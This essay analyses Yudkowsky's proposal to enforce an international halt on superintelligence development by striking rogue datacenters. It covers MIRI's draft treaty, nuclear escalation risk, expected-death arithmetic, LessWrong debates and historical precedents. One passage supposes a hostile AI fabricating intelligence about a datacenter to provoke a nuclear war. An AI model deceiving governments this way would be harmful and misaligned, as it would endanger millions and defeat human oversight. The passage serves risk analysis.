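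Under MIRI's *Article XII*, a signatory with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, whether or not the target has signed. Except in emergencies, the attacker should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

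The draft supplies the intermediate steps and the standard of proof that the essay lacked. They are loose, however, because the signatory that wants to strike also decides whether its evidence is credible. An executive council reviews the attack only afterwards.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It kept Article XII almost word for word but changed who runs the agreement. The website's council had fifteen seats, including five for the permanent members of the Security Council, while the new one starts with only the United States and China. They acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated, but they state it because deterrence is central to the plan and works better when everyone understands the consequences. Yudkowsky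 gives the same argument for warning in advance, and written rules also make the power to strike harder to abuse.

They present what he had called extraordinary as ordinary self-defence, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter. This stretches the article, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A country that switches on a datacenter has not attacked anyone in the usual sense.

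Article XII of the draft does not deal with a violator that has nuclear weapons, a striking omission for a reader coming from the Time essay. It also does not limit the attacker to conventional weapons, although the requirement that force be proportionate and the accompanying mention of "narrowly targeted airstrikes" suggest such a limit. Signatories promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression and not to retaliate. This promise might restrain a nuclear-armed member that another member had bombed, but it does not bind a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement.

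The draft by Scher and colleagues also offers no example of anyone doing what Yudkowsky proposes, because none of the attacks it cites was on a nuclear-armed country. It lists the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had a nuclear weapon. For North Korea, which did build one, the precedent is sanctions, and Scher and colleagues concede that these didn't stop it. The lack of an example doesn't prove that bombing a nuclear power's datacenter is unthinkable.

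MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the agreement, puts more weight on avoiding war. It argues that states that take the danger seriously might attack anyway, so the agreement gives them alternatives: inspections, a procedure for settling disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. Signatories only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those that enforce the ban on outsiders, and need not enforce it themselves. The draft therefore makes striking optional for each government, while Yudkowsky's Time essay had called on governments to be willing to strike.

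The November version does not discuss nuclear-armed violators, but Yudkowsky is not named as an author, so we can infer little about his own views from the omission. He stated them plainly again a few months later.

### North Korea and the fabricated quotation

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In it he mostly argued against such attacks, but he also returned to the nuclear question, this time with a different country.

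Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he notes is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs, has stolen chips and built a datacenter that nobody can monitor. He thinks diplomats should tell North Korea sincerely that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that unless it shuts the site down, the two countries will destroy it with conventional weapons out of fear for their own lives and their children's. If diplomacy failed, they would carry out the strike. North Korea might then retaliate with a first use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doesn't think it would, because "that wouldn't end well for them, and they probably know that". But he doesn't think the possibility should frighten the great powers into letting North Korea wreck an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

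This has the same structure as the policy he described in 2023, in which the allies strike with conventional weapons, the other side decides whether to go nuclear, and everyone is told in advance. He now puts the word "conventional" in the threat itself. He also has the United States and China address North Korea together, which partly answers the Spectator's worry about how China would react, provided that China has in fact joined.

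He also defends the first-use taboo more warmly now than in 2023, when he said only that it still made sense to him. He calls it "one of the great triumphs of the post-WW2 era", says he is proud of humanity for keeping to it, and insists that nothing about AI requires anyone to break it.

Yudkowsky wrote angrily that he had never said "nuking datacenters", a phrase people had attributed to him. He argued that there is "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter" when a conventional missile will do. He also objected to "bombing datacenters", since he had written "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that he thought he had phrased it quite carefully, though Time had given him only a day to write the piece.

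Yudkowsky is right that neither "bombing datacenters" nor "nuking datacenters" is in the essay. "Nuking datacenters" is the more unfair of the two because it changes the weapon, and he had publicly ruled out that reading within two days. "Bombing datacenters" leaves out the treaty and the defiance of it, but an airstrike is a bombing. He doesn't identify anyone who printed the nuclear phrase as a quotation. Vice's paraphrase came close, but it was about nuking countries.

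Yudkowsky may also be too confident in conventional missiles. They would probably wreck an ordinary datacenter, which is a large building full of delicate equipment. But a country that expected an attack could put its chips inside a mountain, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. The United States needed its heaviest conventional bombs to attack that plant, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss a site that such bombs can't reach. His statements about the taboo suggest that he would still refuse to use a nuclear weapon, but then an airstrike would no longer be guaranteed to stop the datacenter.

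Changing the example from Russia to North Korea makes the proposal easier to accept. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, and in the 2023 example its retaliation was certain. North Korea has a few dozen, and Yudkowsky expects it to hold back. A government could accept his argument about North Korea and still refuse to bomb a datacenter in Russia. In 2026 he didn't say whether he would still ask a government to do that.

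## Whether he ranks nuclear war above advanced AI

Yudkowsky said on 31 March that he opposed nuclear first use, but he could hold that view and still think a nuclear war would be better than advanced AI. The next day someone on Twitter asked him, more or less, how bad a war he would accept to avoid advanced AI, and he posted a reply that he later deleted.

### The deleted tweet

The questioner said that Yudkowsky had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky replied that there should be more than enough survivors living near one another "to form a viable reproductive population", and that they should have a lasting food supply. If so, he wrote, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

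The best surviving record of the exchange is a comment on Ngo's LessWrong post *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*. The commenter quoted part of the question and the whole answer, and said Yudkowsky deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike. Nobody in the thread disputed the quotation. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Yudkowsky, printed the same answer word for word in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), and dated the exchange to three days after the essay, which is 1 April 2023. Torres doesn't mention the deletion, so we have only the commenter's word for the reason. Ngo's post went up a few minutes before midnight UTC on 1 April, according to LessWrong's index page for *Decoupling vs Contextualizing*, so the comment can't be older than that.

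Torres also tried to quantify Yudkowsky's answer. A viable population might be as small as 150 people, though more cautious estimates put it at 40,000. Torres subtracted 40,000 from a world population of about 8.054 billion and concluded that Yudkowsky thought more than eight billion people should be "allowed" to die. That is a little unfair, since "allowed" was the questioner's word and Yudkowsky had asked for a margin. But the question was about the maximum number of deaths, and Yudkowsky answered with a minimum number of survivors, which would permit nearly everyone to die.

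In the tweet he went well beyond the Time essay. He seems to accept almost any catastrophe that leaves a breeding population, whereas billions of people might survive the full nuclear exchange he mentioned in the essay.

### Threatening a war and preferring one

The commenter posted the tweet during an argument. Someone had written that Yudkowsky was fine with airstrikes that led to global nuclear war if they slowed AI down. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had neither said nor thought this. According to the reply, he had said only that AI was bad enough to draw a red line around, and nuclear states draw red lines around many things much less bad than a nuclear war.

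The commenter who then cited the tweet saw no evidence that Yudkowsky wanted a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude from the tweet that he would "trade nuclear devastation for preventing AGI".

A defender answered that most nuclear powers would make a similar trade to prevent the other side's victory. The defender argued that a government that cared only about the number of human survivors should not fire back at incoming missiles, because doing so would kill more people and make a nuclear winter more likely. Governments promise to fire back anyway, to deter others from launching. The defender called this "hardly less insane" than Yudkowsky's proposal, but thought it made some sense as a way to keep the peace.

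The critic replied that committing yourself to a war to deter something is very different from preferring the war to that thing. Suppose a government has sworn to answer an invasion of its ally with nuclear weapons, and the invasion happens anyway. If the government only wanted to deter the invasion, it now has good reason to wish it could back out, since a nuclear war is worse than losing the ally. A government that preferred nuclear war to losing the ally would not wish to back out.

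The defender replied that a threat isn't credible if you admit you would rather not carry it out, so anyone who wants to deter has to talk as though they preferred the war. If so, you can't tell from what people say whether they prefer war or are bluffing. The critic agreed about credibility but said that governments would be making the threat, so it was their credibility that mattered. The critic also doubted that Yudkowsky was hiding his real views.

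The critic seems right about the tweet. The questioner asked how great a loss would be acceptable, and Yudkowsky answered that question. He wasn't warning any country, and there was no datacenter for anyone to give up. The Russian example in his March 31 addendum, in which nuclear retaliation is certain, also gives the critic's reading some support.

None of this means he hopes for a war, since someone can prefer a war to AGI and still much prefer neither. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he wrote that the force behind his proposed law is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

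Another participant defended the preference itself, writing that a nuclear war that most people don't survive is terrible, but an AI that destroys all life on Earth is worse. A third commenter added that Ngo's post had used such rankings as an example of claims that don't recommend any action. The critic more or less accepted the ranking but objected to the assumption that AGI would destroy everything.

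### Counting expected deaths

In the same thread, two other commenters disagreed about whether calculations can help with such questions. One said you can always fudge the numbers to get the answer you want. The other replied that it is even easier to mislead people without numbers, and that showing your working makes the fudging easier to see. The first conceded that a calculation at least forces people to state their values. The numbers that follow are illustrative and mainly show which assumptions matter.

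The earlier inequality also works with numbers of deaths. Let *N* now be the number of people who would die in the war and *E* the number alive today, with *q* still the chance that the strike causes a nuclear war and *p* the cut in extinction risk. The strike lowers expected deaths only if

*q* × *N* < *p* × *E*.

If the strike has a 10% chance of causing a war that kills 5 billion people, it causes 0.5 billion expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths, so the strike has to lower that risk by more than 6.25 percentage points to prevent more expected deaths than it causes. The threshold is 31.25 points if the chance of war is 50%, and 0.625 points if it is 1%.

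Whether a strike could lower the risk by 6.25 points depends on the initial risk, and estimates of that vary widely. In an academic article, Torres contrasts the estimates of Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95%, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Ord's term includes some disasters that people would survive, so his figure for extinction alone may be lower. Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Elon Musk sees a 10–20% chance of killer robots murdering everyone. A New York Times reporter, in a profile that Currier (2025) excerpts, recalls that Yudkowsky gave a figure of 99.5% when they first met.

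| Chance of extinction without the strike | Who has given a figure near this | Share of the danger that the strike must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nobody (illustrative) | More than all of it, so no strike is worth it |
| 10% | Ord | 63% |
| 20% | Musk, at the top of his range | 31% |
| 95% | Yudkowsky | 7% |

justsaying, who had called the bombing policy "absolutely insane" for anyone below 20%, was therefore too sweeping if the chance of war is only 10%. At 20% the strike would still have to remove almost a third of the danger, though, which is a lot to ask of one air raid. All these estimates cover AI in general, over years or decades, and not a single building. If the halt is holding everywhere else, the rogue datacenter may account for most of the remaining danger. If other countries are cheating too, or the owner can rebuild within a year, the strike may hardly lower the risk at all.

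The sum also counts everyone who dies in the war as someone who would otherwise have lived. Someone who thinks AI is nearly certain to cause extinction would expect most of those people to die anyway, so it helps to compare expected survivors instead. A 10% chance of losing 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people leaves an average of 7.5 billion to be saved from AI. Assuming a war wouldn't change the danger from AI, the strike increases the expected number of survivors if it raises humanity's chance of surviving AI by more than one fifteenth of its original value. That threshold is 6 percentage points if the chance starts at 90%, but only a third of a point if it starts at 5%.

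As people become more pessimistic about AI, they should become much more willing to risk a war, even for a very small improvement in the odds of avoiding an AI catastrophe. This probably explains why Yudkowsky's proposal looks reasonable to him and reckless to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, even if they agree about how likely the war is.

### How sure of doom one has to be

The critic on LessWrong accepted that if AGI certainly means the death of everything, nuclear devastation is preferable, but called such certainty "a bit scandalous". Confident predictions about future technology have often been wrong, the critic argued, and Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI had never published a formal account of why it was so confident. (The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares partly meets this complaint, but they wrote it for a general audience.)

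One reply was that certainty depends on how carefully people build AGI. You might not expect an epidemic if someone studied smallpox in a high-security laboratory, but you would if they juggled vials of it in a crowded square. The critic answered that scientists have a well-tested theory of how smallpox spreads, but not of how superintelligent AI would behave. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like 99.5%, but little reason to settle on a low one, because without a tested theory nobody can show that the danger is small.

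Another commenter said that nobody needs certainty, since the choice is between a risk from AGI and a risk of nuclear devastation. A few days later a separate LessWrong post, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), argued similarly that a "non-trivial existential risk" is enough for most people to regard building AGI as an act of aggression. Even if that is true, a legitimate grievance against a country that endangers them doesn't entitle people to every possible response. To justify an airstrike that might start a nuclear war, they would have to show that it removes enough of the danger.

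The critic replied that the tweet was about accepting actual devastation, not just a risk of it. The two were talking about different things, and each was right about one of them. The policy in the Time essay involves *some risk* of a nuclear exchange, so nobody has to be certain of doom to support it. On the illustrative numbers, a 20% chance of extinction could be enough if the strike worked well.

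The tweet's claim requires much greater confidence that AGI would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a certain nuclear war that left 40,000 survivors and completely removed the danger from AI would be better than building AGI only if AGI gave humanity less than one chance in 200,000 of surviving. Even Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5% leaves one chance in 200, or 40 million expected survivors out of 8 billion people. By that figure, the war would have to leave more than 40 million people alive to be the better option. A viable population is far smaller than that, even with a generous margin.

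Yudkowsky can't get from 99.5% to the tweet by counting only the people alive today. He must also be counting something else, and the tweet's last words, about reaching the stars, suggest that it is humanity's long-term future.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents anyone from being born afterwards. If those future lives count, extinction becomes much worse than a war that leaves survivors. Suppose extinction would prevent 72 billion future lives as well as ending the present 8 billion. The strike in the first example would then have to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.625 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure.

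Longtermists hold that the long-run future matters enormously to what we should do now, and some of them have estimated that 10^58 minds could live in the part of the universe we can reach. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, complains that a billion deaths today are "not even significant" compared with that number.

The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström had worried about this kind of reasoning years earlier, in his book *Here Be Dragons*. In his example, as Truthdig retells it, the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. If the president counts only people now alive, the expected death toll is about 8,000, far too few to justify killing more than 80 million Germans to stop him. If the president counts 10^58 future minds, the expected toll is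 10^52, and a full-scale nuclear attack on Germany seems justified. Häggström took this as a reason not to trust the calculation.

Häggström's president uses nuclear weapons against a country, which Yudkowsky never proposed. The probabilities also differ hugely, since Yudkowsky thinks the danger is close to certain and the lunatic's chance is one in a million. But Häggström's example shows that an argument of this form doesn't depend on the danger being likely if the future is given enough weight.

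Haldar and the imaginary president both overlook that a nuclear war might itself destroy humanity's future, by causing extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers. If a war has a 1% chance of doing that, a strike with a 10% chance of starting the war puts the whole future at a 0.1% risk. To be justified, the strike has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, however many future lives we count. If the war has a 10% chance of destroying the future, the strike has to lower the risk from AI by more than a full point. Yudkowsky's conditions in the tweet, that the survivors live near one another and have food, look like an attempt to describe a war from which humanity could recover.

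It also matters which future Yudkowsky wants. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres argues that he cares about humanity's survival mainly as a step towards superior digital beings. As evidence, Torres quotes him saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get "godlike" superintelligences who care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". Torres reports that Yudkowsky also insisted this isn't the choice we face.

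Torres also cites a 2024 MIRI report that calls it "tragic" never to build AI that is smarter than humans. So Yudkowsky ranks nuclear war above advanced AI only when people build the AI before they know how to make it safe, because he expects such AI to leave nothing of value behind. This makes the ranking less strange, but it may also mean fewer people share it. A person who cares about human beings, and not about whatever might replace them, could find his account of what a war would preserve cold.

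Others give possible people no weight, because they think nobody is harmed by never existing. They can still think extinction is especially bad for those who live through it, since nobody will be left to benefit from their work. But they can't use 10^58 future lives to offset 5 billion deaths, so for them the required reduction stays fairly close to 6.25 points.

### Agreeing on the ranking and refusing the strike

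Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban, which is stricter than anything Yudkowsky asks for. But Torres still condemns military action that risks a thermonuclear war. These positions are consistent because Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building such a system, and if that is right, bombing a datacenter now would remove very little danger.

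The critic on LessWrong also separated the ranking from the policy. When another commenter wrote that billions of deaths were the only realistic outcome of what Yudkowsky wanted, the critic disagreed, saying that Yudkowsky's proposal might simply stop large training runs. The critic found the proposal too vague to judge how likely it was to cause a war, but thought Yudkowsky was "too willing to risk billions dead".

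Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger may still reject the strike. In a 2026 debate about the Time essay, the podcaster Liron Shapira and his guest John Alioto discussed whether the policy is bad if the probability of doom is high. The policy could still be bad if bombing a nuclear power would very probably start a war, or if something short of bombing would remove most of the danger.

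Another objection doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being wrong. In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, Ngo suggests that when many people reject your claim that a war is the lesser evil, starting it alone may be like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. There, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose one government is sure that AI will kill everyone, and another is just as sure that a halt would leave its people defenceless. If each goes to war whenever it calculates that war is the lesser evil, both wars happen. Both governments might do better under a rule that nobody starts a war based on a belief that most others don't share. Ngo says the same can hold when people disagree about values, such as how much future generations count.

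Yudkowsky partly avoids this objection because he wants an alliance of major powers to act, not one frightened government. The belief that a large training run could kill everyone would no longer be eccentric if the United States, China and most other countries shared it. But they would be bombing a country that had looked at the same evidence and stayed out of the alliance, and its people would be among the first to die if the strike led to war.

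## Whether threatening strikes on a nuclear power would lead to nuclear war

The calculations above assumed a chance, usually 10%, that a strike would start a nuclear war. titotal's post on brinkmanship argued that threatening to bomb a nuclear power's datacenters would make nuclear war much more likely and do nothing about AI. titotal granted that the policy might make sense to someone nearly certain of doom, and wrote the post for people who were less certain.

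### An ultimatum from China

titotal asks readers to suppose that Xi Jinping has decided that AI threatens human survival. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb the datacenters of Silicon Valley. titotal puts the chance that the United States would comply at under 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff, and they would worry that giving in would invite another ultimatum, from China or from anyone else who had noticed that it worked. They would be more likely to speed up AI research, in the hope of a defence against nuclear weapons, and to hide their datacenters. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or bomb California. The risk of nuclear war would have gone up and the danger from AI would not have gone down.

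This exercise is useful because it puts American readers in the position of the country under threat. But Xi's demand is harsher than Yudkowsky's. Xi says nothing about China's own laboratories, so a president who complied would hand China the lead, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan the countries making the threat have shut down their own clusters. Xi also wants the Americans to tear down an existing industry in public. Yudkowsky's alliance would mostly warn a country not to build something it doesn't have yet, and a government can obey such a warning quietly.

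titotal did consider the fact that Yudkowsky wanted many countries to act together, and wasn't moved by it. If a nuclear-armed country refuses to sign and negotiations fail, titotal wrote, the world is back in the ultimatum scenario. That is true on the last day, when the alliance has to bomb or back down. It is less true of the months before, when the holdout is deciding whether to defy nearly everyone it trades with.

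Nuclear powers have sometimes given in to threats. In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, blockaded the island and prepared to bomb it. The Soviets agreed within two weeks, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. So 1% is probably too low, at least when the threat comes with an offer. Still, the missiles were in Cuba, not Russia, and Kennedy put the odds of disaster at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025).

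### Sanctions, small countries and false alarms

titotal also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better things to do. It could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research. It could impose sanctions on a holdout, cut off its internet or stop its supply of chips. People in that world should also think extinction less likely than we do, which makes a nuclear gamble harder to justify.

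Yudkowsky could answer that a holdout's datacenter may not leave enough time for research. He thought the safety problem could take thirty years to solve. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

titotal is on firmer ground about chips. Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs, so an alliance that controlled the supply could starve most holdouts without bombing anything. Scher and colleagues rely on this too. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. (Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If those controls worked, the alliance would rarely face the choice that Yudkowsky describes. They would work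 badly against a country that had already stockpiled chips or could make its own, which is a fair description of China and a poor one of North Korea.

titotal's moral objection concerns a country with no nuclear weapons at all. Suppose Uganda builds an AI for medical research, hoping to cure a disease that is plaguing the country. Foreign governments order it to stop, under a treaty it never signed, and bomb it if it refuses. titotal acknowledges that they could compensate Uganda in other ways, but still finds this wrong. justsaying, who had first objected only to bombing nuclear powers, later added a note to the comment extending the objection to less powerful countries.

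The example is easier to answer if the treaty limits training runs by size. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run that uses fewer than 10^22 arithmetic operations needs no permission, and one between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, so a modest medical model might well be legal. A run large enough to be dangerous would threaten everyone, including Ugandans, whatever its purpose. But Uganda would have had no say in where the line was drawn, and it couldn't hit back. An alliance that feared nuclear retaliation would be much more willing to bomb Uganda than Russia. Yudkowsky's sentence about nuclear exchange makes his plan fairer in this respect, because the alliance would have to treat the two countries alike.

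titotal's last argument is that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. If such an AI already exists and wants to kill everyone, nuclear war is an obvious way to start. The AI wouldn't even have to build a cluster in Russia. It could fabricate evidence of one, much as false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq, and wait while the alliance ordered Russia to dismantle something that wasn't there.

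An AI able to fool several intelligence agencies could perhaps also fake a missile launch, so it might not need a datacenter policy to start a war. It would also need enough power stations and machinery to survive the war to keep itself running. The argument is stronger without the AI, because governments can make such mistakes without an AI deceiving them. In 2003 they went to war over weapons that did not exist. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by monitoring power use, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers, but a country outside the alliance can keep inspectors out. The alliance would therefore know least about the country it is most likely to bomb. If that country has nuclear weapons, a mistake could be catastrophic, and nobody has a good answer to this.

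### Enforcing a treaty on a country that didn't sign

Mathers, Daniel_Eth and Bensinger were meanwhile arguing in jacquesthibs's thread about what kind of policy this was. Mathers began by warning against naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing something crazy-sounding because a quick calculation favours it. Bensinger replied "Agreed!", although he thought the proposal was a good one. He argued that people could support "international treaties with teeth" without treating them as a licence for every other extreme idea.

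Mathers didn't like the phrase, because "teeth" hardly sounds like war. In that discussion, he said that attacking non-signatories is not treaty enforcement, and Daniel_Eth made the comparison with the ban on biological weapons. Bensinger sided with Daniel_Eth. He thought that, given the belief that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky was unusual only in being frank about what it would mean to treat AGI like nuclear proliferation.

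Responses to nuclear proliferation have been milder than that. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three built nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan faced sanctions, but no alliance bombed any of the three to stop it. North Korea, which signed and later withdrew, also faced sanctions. Iran, which the United States and Israel did bomb, had signed the treaty. So Mathers was right that attacking outsiders goes beyond enforcing a treaty, and Bensinger was wrong that Yudkowsky was only stating normal practice explicitly. Daniel_Eth's narrower claim, that outsiders who openly defy such a ban can expect a response, is better supported, though so far the response has mostly been economic.

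Mathers did see one safeguard. Yudkowsky was recommending extreme action to governments rather than taking it himself, and governments would also hear from experts with less extreme views.

### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

JWS, a commenter in the same thread, offered two precedents for bombing a site without starting a war: Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and its 2007 raid on a suspected reactor in Syria. Yudkowsky also cited the Osirak raid. As JWS understood it, sabre-rattling and proxy conflict followed, but not war. JWS admitted that neither country had nuclear weapons and that "all bets are off" with one that does. Jason noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia over its behaviour. He was right, and the two raids are nearly useless as evidence about escalation because neither Iraq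 nor Syria could have started a nuclear war.

The raids are better evidence about whether bombing works. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found mixed effects. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. She added in a Belfer Center policy brief that year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted the know-how from the reactor in case it later acquired a more suitable one, and had never intended to use this one to make plutonium for bombs.

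In her view, the result depends largely on how far the target's nuclear programme has advanced. A country at the beginning may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Attacks can also drive a programme underground and leave the outside world with a false sense of security. Other governments widely criticised the raid at the time, but according to Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, it eventually became "respectable".

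A nuclear-armed country with a large AI datacenter would probably be at the advanced end of her scale. Its engineers would still know how to train a model after the raid, and they might spread their remaining chips across many smaller sites. If the alliance controlled the supply of new chips, the delay might be longer than Iraq's. But one raid might well not be enough, and each further raid could turn the war nuclear.

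### Attacks on countries that have nuclear weapons

The relevant evidence about escalation comes from attacks on countries that had nuclear weapons. Armies have attacked territory held by such countries at least eight times, counting a repeated campaign as one case, and no one has responded with a nuclear weapon.

| Year | Attacker and target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | China, on the Soviet Union | Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed border island; the two sides clashed for months, then negotiated |
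| 1973 | Egypt and Syria, on Israel | They invaded land Israel had occupied since 1967; Israel fought back with conventional forces |
| 1982 | Argentina, on Britain | Argentina seized the Falkland Islands; Britain retook them |
| 1999 | Pakistan, on India | Pakistani troops entered Indian-held Kashmir near Kargil; India fought them until they withdrew |
| 2019 | India, on Pakistan | Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot; Pakistan replied with air strikes the next day |
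| 2024 | Iran, on Israel | Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones in two attacks; Israel answered with conventional strikes |
| 2024–25 | Ukraine, on Russia | Ukrainian troops occupied part of the Kursk region, and drones later destroyed bombers at Russian air bases |
| 2025 | India, on Pakistan | Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases; Pakistan fired back, and a ceasefire followed after four days |

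India's attacks on Pakistan are the closest precedent for what Yudkowsky proposed. India bombed specific sites in a country that has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and said publicly that its aims were limited. Both times, Pakistan hit back and the fighting stopped within days. Vice was therefore roughly right that bombing a nuclear power leads to fighting, but on this record the fighting usually stays conventional.

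Eight such attacks without nuclear use make a very high risk per attack implausible, but they are too few to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk. If each attack had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear use, a run of eight without any would happen about 0.4% of the time. At 30% per attack it would happen about 6% of the time, and at 10% about 43% of the time.

The record of past attacks probably makes attacking look safer than it is, because governments tend to leave alone the targets that frighten them most. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme during the Cold War, as the Belfer Center brief mentions, but didn't. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that actual attacks are relatively rare. An alliance that took Yudkowsky's advice would not let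 a nuclear threat deter it, so it would attack in the kind of case that is missing from the record because more cautious governments held back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme among its precedents. There, a great power attacked a prized programme in a small, hostile country of the kind Yudkowsky now uses as his example. But secret sabotage may be safer than bombing, because a government can ignore or deny a computer failure in a way it can't with a bombed building.

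There is now a precedent for bombing datacenters too. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on datacenters in any conflict. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted it, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments across the region. One analyst told the Financial Times that disabling some of the chillers, which sit outside the server halls, is enough to shut a datacenter down.

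Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers support Yudkowsky's claim that conventional weapons can disable a data center, at least an unhardened one. They are weak evidence about escalation, because the Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons and the war had already begun. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before.

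### Mutual sabotage

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time in March 2025, also considered force against AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang asked readers to imagine how the United States might respond if China were about to take an insurmountable lead, which is titotal's thought experiment with the countries swapped. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They expected that a country about to fall behind in this way might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power".

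In the paper behind the essay, they called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, at first by cyberattack and perhaps eventually by strikes on its datacenters. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, theirs doesn't require a worldwide treaty at the start, and it would let AI development continue short of a danger point. Hendrycks's main example of such a point is a fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help.

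Critics of MAIM worried about escalation, as Yudkowsky's critics had. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They argue that a missile attack on a datacenter would probably be worse, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or be sure from outside when the dangerous moment had come. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

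Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Resilience could well make a war between rivals less likely, but it would also make a rogue datacenter much harder to destroy, which is a drawback for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

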